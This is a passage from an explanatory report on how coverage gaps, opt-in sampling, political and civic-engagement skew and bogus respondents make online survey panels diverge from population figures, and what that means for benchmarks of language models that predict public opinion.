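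The two groups differed even though these changes were small. Of the mail respondents, 56% were 65 or older, compared with 24% of the online respondents, and 42% had family incomes below $20,000, compared with 10%. The mail respondents were also more religious and more conservative. The changes were small because mail respondents were only about 18% of the panel after weighting, and giving more weight to older and poorer people who were online partly compensated for leaving them out. If leaving out 18% of the panel changes an estimate by 1 point, the mail respondents still differ from the reweighted online respondents by between 5 and 6 points.

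The 18% was well above the 11% of adults who, by Pew's estimate at the time, did not use the internet at all. Nearly half of the mail respondents used the internet but had no email address or would not give one. The study therefore measured the effect of leaving out these internet users as well as people offline. Today's 3% similarly understates how many people an online survey will fail to reach.

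Larger errors appeared within groups. Among people aged 65 and over, online panelists were 10 points more likely than the full panel to say they felt very safe walking in their neighborhood after dark, and interest in reading the Bible was 10 points lower. Adults under 30 showed no such difference on the Bible question, so the online results understated how much that interest varied with age. In the online results, Black adults were more likely than White adults to have jobs (65% against 61%), but in the full panel they were less likely to (54% against 62%). A benchmark in which a model answers as an older person or a Black American would inherit errors of this kind, even when its national percentages are sound.

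Grotophorst, Dutwin and Bilgen (2023), in *Ensuring Coverage of the Non-Internet Population in Probability-Based Panels*, describe much larger differences. They cite a review of 15 large studies in which people in households without internet access trusted politicians less, knew less about politics and were more sceptical of science. Some differences reached 20 to 40 points, and stock ownership was 71% with internet access and 28% without. This does not contradict Pew's finding that most overall results barely change, because they compare the two groups before any adjustment and chose examples where the groups differ substantially. Leaving out 3% of adults would shift even the stock ownership figure by only 1.3 points.

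The people still offline may also be more unusual than those who were offline ten years ago. Pew observed in 2015 that the offline population was becoming less like everyone else as it shrank. The two terms in the coverage formula, the share of people offline and how much they differ from people online, can therefore move in opposite directions, but the share has fallen too far for a growing difference to offset the drop.

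### Tablets and telephone interviews

A panel can include people who are offline by giving them a device and a connection, or by letting them answer in another way. Pew Research Center has done both. It still relied on tablets in April 2024, but by November it was also interviewing by phone. Pew Research Center (2024) reports 9,323 online respondents and 286 telephone respondents. The telephone respondents made up 3% of the total, close to the 4% of adults who were offline at the time.

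The polls in OpinionQA relied on tablets alone, and there is reason to doubt that tablets work as well as phone calls. Grotophorst and colleagues cite European studies in which offline households joined panels less often than others even when the equipment was free. According to further studies, including a 2019 presentation on recruitment for Pew's own panel, households that accepted the equipment completed fewer surveys. Cost is often not the obstacle, and a free tablet is unlikely to appeal to someone who doesn't want to be online. In a 2021 government survey, 58% of offline households said their main reason for not using the internet at home was a lack of need or interest, and only 18% said it was too expensive.

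In the Axios-Ipsos poll, for example, the panel provider gave internet access or tablets to the roughly 5% of panelists who had no internet access at home. Bradley and colleagues found that this group still typically made up only 1% of the people who completed a survey in 2021, when about 7% of US adults did not use the internet.

One drawback of telephone interviews is that people may answer an interviewer differently than they would answer questions on a screen. Grotophorst and colleagues say these effects are generally small and mostly affect sensitive subjects, such as drug use, and questions where "don't know" is offered in only one of the two forms. They conclude that a phone option is better than a tablet. Their employer, NORC, offers a phone option in its AmeriSpeak panel, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. If speaking to an interviewer shifted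 the answers of the 3% who respond by phone by 10 points, the overall result would change by 0.3 points.

Their evidence that AmeriSpeak covers the offline population well is less convincing. They report that 16% of its recruited households are "non-Internet", compared with 9.7% nationally, based on census data. But the 16% includes households that get online only through a mobile phone, whereas the census counts a mobile data plan as an internet subscription.

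Opt-in samples usually have no way to include people without internet access, such as providing a tablet or interviewing them by phone. Weights can make older and poorer volunteers count for more, but the volunteers who stand in for offline people are all online.

### Countries where most people are offline

Surveys that cover many countries, such as the World Values Survey behind GlobalOpinionQA, still rely heavily on face-to-face interviews. An interviewer can visit a village with no internet access and read the questions aloud to someone who cannot read. An online survey in the average low-income country would leave out most of the population, which is why the error in the table above reaches 13.6 points.

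That error is based on an assumed 20-point difference in opinion, and the true difference could be larger or smaller. In a country like this, people online are the unusual group, since they tend to be younger and more urban than everyone else. Weighting is also harder, because if hardly any older villagers are online, a survey must either give a few of them very large weights or leave them out.

Phone surveys reach more people than online surveys, but not everyone. ITU estimates that 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. Face-to-face interviews have the best coverage of the three, but people may be less candid with a stranger in their home, and the interviewer may have to translate.

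The choice of countries can hide how many people are offline. Sherwood News reports on a Pew survey of 24 countries in which the median share of adults who do not use the internet was just 9%. Internet use was lowest in India and the three sub-Saharan African countries surveyed, but the median shows little about how low it was there. Even in Japan, a wealthy country, 14% of adults said they do not go online.

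If a benchmark used online panels in every country, its errors would vary widely between countries. Suppose a model predicts the opinions of the whole population perfectly, and people online and offline differ by 20 points on a yes/no question. At the average levels of internet access, the model would score about 0.99 in a high-income country and 0.86 in a low-income one. The model would seem to predict opinions less accurately in low-income countries, but the gap would come only from who could answer the survey.

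## How far off are online panels when the true figure is known?

Survey researchers can measure a panel's total error, whatever its causes, by asking questions to which they already know the answer. Election officials counted how many Americans voted in 2020, and large government surveys estimate how many smoke, rent their home or receive food stamps. The panel's error on each question is the difference between its estimate and the official figure.

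### Six samples and 28 known answers

*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) reports an unusually large test of this kind, run for Pew. In June and July 2021, 29,937 US adults answered the same questionnaire, about 5,000 from each of six sources. Three sources were probability-based panels recruited from random addresses, including Pew's American Trends Panel (ATP). The other three were opt-in samples: one from a marketplace that supplies respondents from many panels, one from a single panel, and one that combined a single panel with several marketplaces. On the probability-based panels, between 1.4% and 7% of the people originally approached completed the survey.

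The opt-in companies filled quotas for age, sex, race and education, and the firm running those surveys removed between 69 and 104 people per sample for poor-quality answers. Mercer and Lau then weighted all six samples to the same population figures for the quota characteristics and others such as volunteering, voter registration, party, religion and internet use. Different weighting targets therefore cannot explain the differences in accuracy, but Pew developed the weighting procedure for its own panel, so it may suit similar panels better.

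The study compared its results with official figures on 28 variables. When a variable had several answers, it averaged the sizes of the errors across them, ignoring whether each was too high or too low. On smoking, for instance, opt-in sample 1 overestimated daily smokers by 10.8 points and occasional smokers by 3.9, and underestimated former smokers by 3.9 and people who had never smoked regularly by 9.7. The average absolute error was (10.8 + 3.9 + 3.9 + 9.7)/4, or 7.1 points, compared with 1.0 for probability-based panel 1.

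Across all 28 variables, the average absolute error was 2.6 points for the probability-based panels (2.3, 3.0 and 2.5) and 5.8 points for the opt-in samples (6.4, 6.1 and 5.0). Errors exceeded 5 points in 9 of 84 results from the probability-based panels and 43 of 84 from the opt-in samples. Even 2.6 points is well above the roughly 0.6-point error typical of a simple random sample of 5,000 on an evenly split question. On such a question, an error of 2.6 points corresponds to an effective sample size of about 370, and an error of 5.8 points to about 74.

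The table shows the errors on eight questions, in percentage points, for samples 1, 2 and 3 of each type.

| Question | Official figure | Opt-in samples | Probability-based panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household received food stamps in 2020 | 11.1% | +18.9, +18.8, +10.6 | +2.9, +7.9, +7.4 |
| Received workers' compensation in 2020 | 0.4% | +9.7, +11.2, +7.2 | +1.0, +2.5, +1.2 |
| Worked at any time in 2020 | 64.2% | −11.7, −12.5, −8.1 | −3.9, +1.0, −1.1 |
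| Married | 51.8% | −10.7, −5.9, −7.6 | +2.0, +1.0, −0.9 |
| Has a retirement account | 49.9% | −7.0, −3.5, −2.2 | +3.2, +1.5, −0.3 |
| Fully vaccinated against COVID-19 | 57.2% (59.6% for panel 3) | −0.1, +2.7, +4.7 | +8.9, +5.7, +5.4 |
| Voted in 2020, among eligible voters | 66.2% | −0.6, −0.4, +3.0 | +8.9, +7.6, +8.2 |
| Voted for Trump, among voters | 46.9% | −3.8, −2.6, −2.6 | −5.0, −0.8, −3.7 |

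All three probability-based panels overstated turnout by 8 or 9 points, because they overrepresent politically and civically engaged people. They did so even though their weights matched the population on voter registration. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the official turnout figure, and the opt-in samples were also closer than the probability-based panels on vaccination.

Only three of the 28 variables (turnout, vaccination and presidential vote) have official figures from administrative counts rather than another survey. On these three, the average error was 4.8 points for the probability-based panels and 1.6 for the opt-in samples, the reverse of the overall result. The topics may explain this, since engaged people are probably more likely both to vote and to get vaccinated. But the government surveys used for the other 25 variables also depend on people agreeing to answer,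 so they could share some errors with the panels and make the panels look slightly more accurate than they are.

Averaging can also hide a large error on one answer, as it did for the presidential vote. Both types of sample had an average error of only 1.2 points across the five possible answers, but three of those answers (two minor candidates and "other") had almost no support and so left little room for error. Both types underestimated Trump's share by about 3 points on average.

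### Errors for young and Hispanic adults

Mercer and Lau had official figures for population groups on 25 of the variables. On those variables, the opt-in samples were off by an average of 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, while the probability-based panels were off by 3.6 for each group. For people aged 65 and over, the opt-in error was only 2.6. A reference distribution for young or Hispanic Americans could therefore be much less accurate than the national one, especially if it comes from an opt-in sample.

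Many of these respondents may be neither young nor Hispanic. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all adults answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, as did 15% of those who gave an age under 30 and 19% of those who said they were Hispanic. On the probability-based panels, the shares were 1% or 2%. Mercer and Lau attribute most of this pattern to bogus respondents, people who answer without trying to be truthful. In a journal article based on the same data, *Exploring the assumption that commercial online nonprobability survey respondents are answering in good faith* (2024), Kennedy, Mercer and Lau also conclude that selection is unlikely to explain the largest group errors. Part of the 5.8 points therefore comes from false answers rather than selection bias.

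False "yes" answers cannot explain all of the error. They would raise the share of people who say they worked in 2020, but the opt-in samples put that share 8 to 13 points too low. This suggests that people with jobs were less likely to be in these samples.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

The averages depend on which facts researchers choose. Four of the 28 variables concern government benefits, on which the opt-in samples did especially badly. Without those four, the average error would be 4.7 points for the opt-in samples, still about twice the 2.3 points for the probability-based samples.

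Official figures can also be wrong. At first, all six samples seemed to greatly overstate how many people had retirement accounts. Mercer and Lau then found studies showing that the official figure was much too low, and they replaced it with one from another government survey. Their figure for food allergies dates from 2010. All six samples were 3 to 7 points above it, and some of that difference could be a real increase over the next 11 years.

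### Earlier and later comparisons

*The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* (MacInnis and Krosnick, 2019) measures the accuracy of surveys that eight firms conducted in 2012. It uses root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. On 30 measures that no firm had used for quotas or weights, the error was 4.9 points for a randomly recruited internet panel and between 6.4 and 9.4 for six opt-in panels. Two panels that mixed random recruits with other members had errors of 6.0 and 6.3. These figures aren't directly comparable with Pew's, but random recruitment gave more accurate results in both studies.

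Pew Research Center's *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (2016) found that accuracy depended on which company supplied the opt-in sample, and that errors for Black and Hispanic adults were widespread. *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates* (Rohr, Silber and Felderer, 2025) compared eight surveys in Germany with official statistics and a high-quality face-to-face survey. The opt-in surveys were clearly less accurate on single percentages and averages, but the gap was smaller for relationships between variables. The larger gap is the relevant one for benchmarks, because a reference distribution is a set of single percentages.

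A US study with 19,820 respondents found no consistent winner. Enns, Barry and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey*, used data collected around the 2022 midterm elections by phone and online, from both random and opt-in samples. They checked three facts:

- Republicans won 51.4% of the two-party vote for the House of Representatives. The random samples of adults put it at 51.2% and the opt-in samples at 48.8%.
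- The random samples were closer on how many households paid for internet access.
- The opt-in samples were somewhat closer on the number of children born since 2012, which the researchers knew from birth records.

Random selection did not guarantee accuracy even on the vote. The two least accurate samples, of registered voters contacted by mail and text message, put the Republican share at about 45%. Three facts are too few to rank the methods in general, but they show that the ranking can change from one question to the next.

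### Election polls and the dispute between survey firms

Mercer and Lau acknowledge that random samples have not had their usual advantage in recent election polls. Enns and Marshall (2026) rely heavily on this exception in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, where they argue that random sampling is no longer a reliable sign of an accurate survey. Both work for Verasight, a firm that sells random-sample and opt-in surveys, so they have a commercial interest. They report that across 355 polls from the last two months of the 2020 presidential campaign, random-sample polls were off by 6 points on average, more than opt-in polls. All 81 random-sample polls overstated support for Joe Biden.

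The evidence from 2024 is less clear. Random samples were 0.9 points more accurate overall, but opt-in samples were 1 point more accurate among polls that met a transparency standard. Elections may be unusually easy for opt-in samples because pollsters can weight by party, which is a good predictor of how people vote. For most other questions, none of the usual weighting variables predicts the answers as well.

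Enns and Marshall also object that Pew's three opt-in samples do not represent the best opt-in samples. All three used simple quotas, two drew respondents from marketplaces, and none used a more sophisticated method such as the Cooperative Election Study's sample matching. This is a good reason not to apply the 5.8-point average to every opt-in sample. It is a weaker defense of benchmarks that use paid volunteers or Reddit voters without weighting or matching them.

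Verasight has also run most of Pew's test on its own panel, leaving out three questions on vaccination and current work. Enns, Goranson and colleagues (2023), in *We Replicated Pew Research Center's Recent Benchmarking Study*, surveyed 4,047 of its panelists and found smaller errors than in any of Pew's three opt-in samples. But Verasight recruits some of its panelists through random mailings and text messages, so the result does not show how accurate a purely opt-in sample can be. The team also compared answers from September 2023 with the official figures Pew had used for 2021.

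Verasight was more accurate than at least one of Pew's three probability-based panels "more than 50 percent of the time". This is less impressive than it sounds, because if all four panels were equally accurate, Verasight would come last about a quarter of the time and so beat at least one of the others about 75% of the time.

NORC, which sells access to a probability-based panel, has the opposite commercial interest. In *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, Bilgen and Dutwin (2026) say the evidence overwhelmingly favours random samples, but the accuracy comparisons they cite were published between 2007 and 2020. Enns and Marshall reply that even the newest of these, a review, relies on data from 2012 and earlier. A few months before, in *It's Time to Be Honest About the Limitations of Nonprobability Survey Panels*, Dutwin (2025) conceded that opt-in samples often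 come close to official figures at the national level, but argued that the main problem was with smaller groups. Pew's 2021 data support his point about smaller groups, but Pew's opt-in samples were also far off on many national figures.

### From errors on facts to errors on opinions

In its 2021 questionnaire, Pew also asked whether most people can be trusted, whether the country was headed in the right direction, and what respondents thought of Joe Biden. None of these questions is among the 28 variables, because no census or government record shows what all adults think. Election results come closest to an official figure for opinion, but they cover only people who voted. For most questions in an opinion benchmark, researchers must therefore infer a panel's error from other evidence.

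Researchers can compare an online sample with a survey that seems more trustworthy, as Rohr and colleagues did with face-to-face interviews. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, lists nine studies in which opt-in samples were less accurate on political and social attitudes and behaviors. The list mixes attitudes with behaviors, since it includes the vaccination study by Bradley and colleagues, whose official figures covered doses given and not attitudes. A survey used as the standard has errors of its own, so a disagreement does not show which of the two surveys is wrong.

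It is risky to assume that a panel that is accurate on facts is also accurate on opinions, because accuracy does not always carry over even from one fact to another. MacInnis and Krosnick ranked the firms by their accuracy on basic characteristics such as age and education, and again by their accuracy on other facts. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.10, which gives no support for assuming a relationship, though nine samples are too few to rule out a moderate one. A match on a characteristic that the firm used for quotas or weights is especially weak evidence of accuracy on other questions, because the firm made the sample match. Pew's panels matched the population on voter registration but missed turnout, which is closely related, by 8 points or more.

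The size of an error on a factual question may not carry over to opinion questions either. Suppose 8% of respondents say "yes" to everything and the rest match the population. If the true share of "yes" is p, the error is 8 × (1 − p) points. For workers' compensation, which 0.4% of adults received, that is 8.0 points, close to the average error of 9.4 points in Pew's opt-in samples. On an evenly split yes/no opinion question, the same respondents would cause an error of 4 points. Large errors on rare benefits therefore overstate the error these respondents cause on most opinion questions.

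Inferring errors on opinions from errors on facts is sounder when a known error shows that the panel has too many people of a certain kind, and their opinions are known to differ from everyone else's. The error on an opinion is then the group's excess share times the difference in opinion, as with people who are offline. Pew's probability-based panels had about 8 percentage points too many voters. If voters and nonvoters differ by 20 points on an issue, this excess shifts the result by 0.08 × 20, or 1.6 points. They would have to differ by more than 30 points to shift it by 2.6 points, the average error on facts.

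This calculation assumes that panel voters hold the same opinions as other voters, and that panel nonvoters hold the same opinions as other nonvoters. The second assumption is more doubtful, because someone who does not vote but regularly answers questions about politics is probably not a typical nonvoter.

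## How do political leaning and civic engagement skew the answers?

Nonvoters who join a panel are one example of people who match the population on a known characteristic and still give unusual answers. Political differences between respondents and other adults take three forms, and a sample can have all of them:

- Party skew means that the sample has too many supporters of one party.
- Engagement skew means that it has too many people who follow politics, vote or give money to campaigns.
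- Within-party skew means that the members of a party who answer hold different opinions from the members who don't.

### What adjusting for party leaves behind

Suppose adults are evenly split between Democrats and Republicans, and a pollster asks about a new federal health program. Democrats join the panel more readily than Republicans, and the Republicans who join trust the government more than those who don't join.

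| | Population | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, share of adults | 50% | 60% |
| Democrats in favor | 80% | 80% |
| Republicans, share of adults | 50% | 40% |
| Republicans in favor | 40% | 50% |
| All adults in favor | 60% | 68% |

The pollster gives each Republican more weight until the parties are even. Support falls from 68% to 65%, which is still 5 points too high because the extra weight goes to the Republicans who took part, who are unusually trusting. Weighting by party can't recover the answers of the Republicans who didn't take part.

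Adjusting can even make the result worse. If only 30% of the panel's Republicans had been in favor, the unadjusted result would have been 60%, correct by luck, and the adjustment would have lowered it to 55%.

Within-party skew matters more for benchmarks that ask a model to answer as a member of a party. In the table, the reference distribution for Republicans is off by 10 points, twice the error that remains in the national figure. Party skew does not affect the Republican distribution, because it contains only Republicans.

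Pollsters have seen signs of this problem in their own samples. Global Strategy Group, a Democratic polling firm, blames nonresponse for most of the polling error in 2020. Its *Improving Polling Accuracy in 2025 and Beyond* (2025) reports that respondents and nonrespondents had different attitudes, which the firm's usual controls for party and demographics missed. Research Live's *Liberal US voters ‘overrepresented’ in surveys* reports that another firm, Data for Progress, found too many liberal activists in its 2020 polls. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* acknowledges that its American Trends Panel (ATP) still had slightly too many Kamala Harris voters in 2025 after weighting by party.

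### A panel of activists

Hopkins and Gorton (2024), in *On the Internet, No One Knows You’re an Activist*, measured engagement skew without relying on self-reports. They ran an unpaid, opt-in panel of about 11,000 Pennsylvanians from 2020 to 2022 with the survey firm Civiqs. They recruited 48% of the members through advertisements on Facebook, Google and Instagram, and the rest already belonged to Civiqs's panel. They looked members up in official voter files, which record whether a person voted, and checked the panel against campaign contributions, election results and census data.

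| Election | Turnout among panelists found in the voter files | Actual turnout in Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 midterm | 87% | 58% |
| 2020 primary | 72% | 34% |

Given the panel's turnout, someone who voted in 2018 must have been nearly five times as likely to end up in it as someone who did not. The ratio is about the same for the primary. These figures exclude panelists whom the researchers could not find in the voter files. Some of them had probably never registered, so turnout in the whole panel may have been lower.

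The panelists also gave money to campaigns and attended Trump rallies at far higher rates than other Pennsylvanians. Yet the panel was roughly balanced between the parties, so weighting it by party would have changed little, and checking its party balance would not have revealed that its members were unusually active in politics. The panel also underrepresented young voters and racial and ethnic minorities, especially Black and Latino voters without college degrees.

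Hopkins and Gorton tried to reduce the skew by specifically recruiting less engaged people, but gained few of them. They also ran an experiment before and after the November 2021 election to test whether people respond more when their side is doing well, and found no sign that they do. They conclude that "survey participation is itself a political behavior".

The Pennsylvania panel, which was unpaid and limited to one state, is probably close to the worst case. Payment gives people with no interest in politics a reason to answer, and the researchers warn that unpaid surveys may attract strong partisans. The probability-based panels in Pew's comparison had about 8 percentage points too many voters, while the Pennsylvania panel had 29 points too many for the 2018 midterm. If voters and nonvoters differ by 20 points on an issue, an 8-point excess of voters shifts the result by 1.6 points and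 a 29-point excess shifts it by 5.8.

### How engagement turned into a party error in Britain

Polls before the 2015 British general election showed the Conservatives and Labour about level, but the Conservatives won by almost 7 points. An inquiry led by the statistician Patrick Sturgis concluded in 2016 that the main cause of the error was unrepresentative samples with too many Labour supporters. In a 2017 article, the political scientists Jonathan Mellon and Christopher Prosser traced much of this to nonvoters missing from the samples.

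Their explanation is that weighting a sample of engaged people by age can give the poll too many young voters. Suppose 30% of adults are young and half of them vote, while 80% of older adults do. Young people then make up 21% of voters. But if almost everyone in a poll's sample votes, weighting young people to their correct 30% of adults also makes them almost 30% of the poll's voters. Young voters leaned towards Labour, so the poll overstated Labour's support.

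A poll can have the correct age distribution and still include too many politically engaged young people. Polls of all adults have this problem too, even though they don't need to predict who will vote, because they use the answers of engaged young people to represent those of disengaged ones.

### From an error on the vote to an error on the issues

Most benchmark questions concern issues, and an election result can't show directly how far off those answers are. In 2021, Pew Research Center's *What 2020’s Election Poll Errors Tell Us* estimated the effect by simulation. Polls before the 2020 election had overstated Joe Biden's lead, and Pew calculated how much an error of that kind would change its results on other subjects:

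1. After the election, Pew asked the members of the ATP whether they had voted and for whom. It also knew which party they preferred.
2. It took 48 questions on issues such as immigration and health care, which the same people had answered in nine surveys during 2020.
3. It weighted the answers so that Biden led by 4.4 points among voters, his true margin, and the parties were level among nonvoters.
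4. It weighted the same answers again so that Biden led by 12 points among voters and Democrats led by 10 among nonvoters. Twelve points was the largest lead in any major news organization's national poll in the last two weeks of the campaign.

The two versions hardly differed. For most of the 198 answer options across the 48 questions, the share of people choosing them changed by less than half a percentage point. The average change was under 1 point and the largest was 3. Approval of Donald Trump's performance as president was 39% in the accurate version and 36% in the tilted one. The share who said the country had controlled the coronavirus as well as it could fell from 38% to 35%. Answers on the size of government, immigration and climate change differed by 2 points.

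These shifts are small partly because replacing 1% of voters can change a lead by two points. Replacing a Trump voter with a Biden voter takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so replacing 3.8% of voters is enough to make a lead 7.6 points too large. Among nonvoters, replacing 5% creates a false 10-point lead. Nonvoters were 37% of Pew's sample after the election, so about 4% of the whole sample differs between the versions.

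The error on an issue is this 4% multiplied by the difference in opinion between the two parties' supporters. A difference of 50 points gives an error of 2 points, and a difference of 20 gives 0.8. Even on divisive issues, the difference is well below 100 points because many people disagree with their own party. In one 2020 survey, 23% of Biden's supporters wanted a smaller government with fewer services, and 31% of Trump's supporters said that newcomers from other countries strengthen American society.

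The result is good evidence that party skew alone has little effect on the answers to most issue questions. It is weaker evidence that issue polls are accurate, because both versions contain the same Trump and Biden voters. If the Trump voters in the panel differ from those outside it, both versions are wrong in the same direction and comparing them cannot reveal the error. Pew acknowledges this limitation and notes, as an example, that believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory could be more common among Trump voters at large than among those in the panel. In the invented health program example, within-party skew caused an error of 5 points, more than the largest shift in Pew's simulation.

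Selection bias is most likely to skew answers when the subject of a question is also a reason for not answering surveys. Pew Research Center suggests that trust may be one such subject. People who distrust the government, universities or science may refuse to take part, in which case a survey would overstate trust in all three. Weighting by party would correct this only to the extent that trust differs by party. OpinionQA includes questions about trust in science.

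The simulation also changed the party balance among voters and nonvoters but did not test the effect of having too few nonvoters. Pew's figures suggest that such a shortage could affect results for party groups. Only 24% of Trump's supporters said the federal government is responsible for making sure all Americans have health coverage, but 55% of Republicans who did not vote said so. Suppose 40% of Republicans are nonvoters but only 20% of those in a sample are. The sample would put Republican support at 30% when it is 36%, and a model that correctly predicted 36% would lose points for making Republicans seem too moderate.

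### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Polls overstated support for the Democrats again in 2024. In *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) analyzed 611 polls from the last two weeks of the campaign for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body. On average, the polls overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.7 points, compared with 4.6 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2016. An error of 2.7 points on the margin is only about 1.4 points on each party's share.

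Part of the remaining error came from who answered. In Republican-leaning areas, polls included too few Republicans relative to Democrats. They also overstated Hispanic voters' support for Harris. Another part came from turnout. Most pollsters assumed an electorate like the previous one, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in those that had backed Biden. In the 2018 and 2022 midterms, the average error in either party's favor was under 1 point, so pollsters can't correct for partisan nonresponse by subtracting the same amount in every election.

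The error reversed in the 2026 midterms, when Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, as Morris (2026) calculates in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. Yet Democrats were more willing than Republicans to take surveys before the election, according to Keeter (2026) in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*. A sample can therefore start with too many Democrats and still understate their support after the pollster adjusts it. Many pollsters now weight by party or past vote, and Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, raises the possibility that these corrections for earlier errors contributed to the new one.

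Morris blames the models that pollsters use to decide which respondents will vote. He compared his own polls, which Verasight conducted, with The Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted in 2026:

- Among respondents who said they would definitely vote, Harris had beaten Trump by 5.2 points in 2024. The Voter Poll put her lead among actual 2026 voters at about 5.
- The same respondents favored Democrats for the House of Representatives by 15.2 points in September and October, close to the projected result of 14.
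- In his final poll, 9% of Trump voters who said they would definitely vote backed a Democrat for the House, compared with 7% in The Voter Poll.

If nonresponse had been the main problem, Democrats or Trump voters who had changed sides should have been missing from the pollster's sample, and they were not. This is a reasonable test, but it covers only his data, and he is judging his own work. The Voter Poll he compares his sample with is also a survey, so both would miss people who avoid all surveys.

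If Morris is right, the 2026 error is weak evidence about reference distributions for all adults, which do not depend on a turnout forecast. The election is still a warning about engagement skew, because the political direction of that skew can change. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Pew survey a month before the election, supporters of Democratic candidates were 17 points more likely than supporters of Republicans to be "extremely motivated" to vote. A sample with too many motivated people would therefore have had too many Democrats.

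In 2026, a sample with too many people who had voted in 2024 could have leaned too Republican. Morris reports that people who skipped the 2024 election and voted in 2026 chose Democrats by 71% to 25%. In 2024, new voters had leaned Republican. The same surplus of regular voters can therefore tilt a panel toward Democrats in one election and toward Republicans in the next.

### How Pew changed its panel

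After the 2020 election, Pew Research Center looked for where its American Trends Panel (ATP) was losing Republicans. *Confronting 2016 and 2020 Polling Limitations* (2021) reports that 45% of new recruits were Republicans or leaned Republican in 2015, but only 40% in 2018 and 38% in 2020. Other surveys showed no such decline in the population. Republicans may have become less willing to join, although the switch from phone to postal recruitment in 2018 could also have contributed.

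Pew found only small political differences in who joined its panel and who left. In 2020, 12% of registered Republicans and 13% of registered Democrats at the sampled addresses joined, a difference that could be due to chance. In the areas that had supported Trump most strongly, 9% of households joined, compared with 8% in the areas most opposed to him and 11% elsewhere. By 2020, 22% of the panelists who had voted for Trump in 2016 had stopped taking surveys, compared with 19% of other voters, and differences in age and education explained the gap.

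The most drastic remedy was Pew Research Center's decision in 2021 to retire about 2,500 of its 13,500 panelists, nearly all of them from groups that answer surveys too readily. Pew considered only people whose weight was 0.5 or less, meaning that the panel had at least twice as many people like them as it should. It exempted Trump supporters and anyone who answered in Spanish, used a Pew tablet, was under 25 or had no education beyond high school. Pew then drew the 2,500 at random from the roughly 3,800 people left, with the most overrepresented people most likely to be chosen. Before any weighting, the remaining panel matched the 2020 vote, 51% for Biden and 47% for Trump.

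In a simulation with two recent surveys, national results changed by less than 1 point on average. The share of adults who thought allegations of voter fraud had received too little attention rose from 31% to 32%. Results for White college graduates changed more, by 2.2 points on average. For example, the share who felt comfortable eating in a restaurant during the pandemic rose from 42% to 45%. Most of the polls in OpinionQA predate the retirement, so their answers for college graduates come from the panel's earlier membership.

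Retiring Democrats from the panel reduces party skew but leaves the skew within each party largely unchanged, because it does not bring in the kinds of Republicans who never joined. Pew made other changes to reach the people its panel was missing. It made a special effort to recruit people who had answered an earlier survey on paper, and gained several hundred new panelists, who it hoped would improve its coverage of older, poorer and less educated Americans. It also rewrote its invitations in plainer language and tested a toll-free number that played recorded questions, before introducing phone interviews in 2024.

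Pew expected the effect of the retirement to fade because the same kinds of people would keep joining and staying. It has since retired more panelists from time to time, at higher rates for college-educated Democrats because they are more likely to remain active. In June 2025 it also added past presidential vote to its weights.

### Paid research pools

Prolific, which supplied the Twin-2K-500 respondents, pays its members, so they don't need an interest in politics to take part, but they still differ politically from other samples. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to artificial minds, gave the same questionnaire about AI to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from Ipsos and other commercial panels. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports the comparison.

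The institute used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, and the sample matched the census closely on age and sex. But it was more liberal than the Ipsos sample, averaging 2.83 compared with 3.14 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative). It was also less religious, with 36% having no religion compared with 22%. More of the Prolific sample had talked with an AI or robot (64% compared with 29%). The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, even after weighting. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample.

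The institute treats the Ipsos sample as the representative one, but that sample also came from commercial panels with quotas, so errors in that sample could account for some of the 9-point gap.

Political leaning explains little of the disagreement between the Prolific and Ipsos samples. The institute estimated how much of each gap came from differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. Together, these differences accounted for 4.3% of the gap in moral concern about AI, and politics alone accounted for 1.7%. On four of the six attitudes the institute examined, the Prolific sample should have scored higher than the Ipsos sample based on the measured differences, but it scored lower.

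Prolific sells samples matched on political affiliation in the United States and the United Kingdom. Such matching can remove party skew, but it would have barely narrowed the gap on these questions.

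## What do insincere and machine-written answers add?

Political leaning and civic engagement can skew a sample even if everyone in it answers truthfully. Online surveys that pay volunteers also attract bogus respondents, who don't answer truthfully and probably caused some of the largest opt-in errors in Pew's 2021 comparison. Language models can now fill in surveys too.

### Why rewards attract bogus respondents

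Anyone can join a typical opt-in panel, and members earn cash or points for each survey they finish. Payment seldom depends on whether the answers are true, so a person who only wants the reward does best by answering as fast as possible.

Many surveys also open with screening questions that exclude people outside the group being studied. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) suggests that bogus respondents may call themselves young or Hispanic to get past these questions, though it says the exact reasons are hard to establish. YouGov, the British polling firm, similarly says that fraudsters claim to belong to hard-to-recruit groups because they expect more surveys and rewards, and that these groups have fewer genuine members to outnumber the fraudsters. One person often controls many fake or semi-automated accounts, says Chris Curtis, a market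 researcher who has worked for YouGov, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival*.

Pew also pays its panelists, but it chooses the addresses and invites people by post, so anyone who wanted multiple accounts would need a separate invitation for each.

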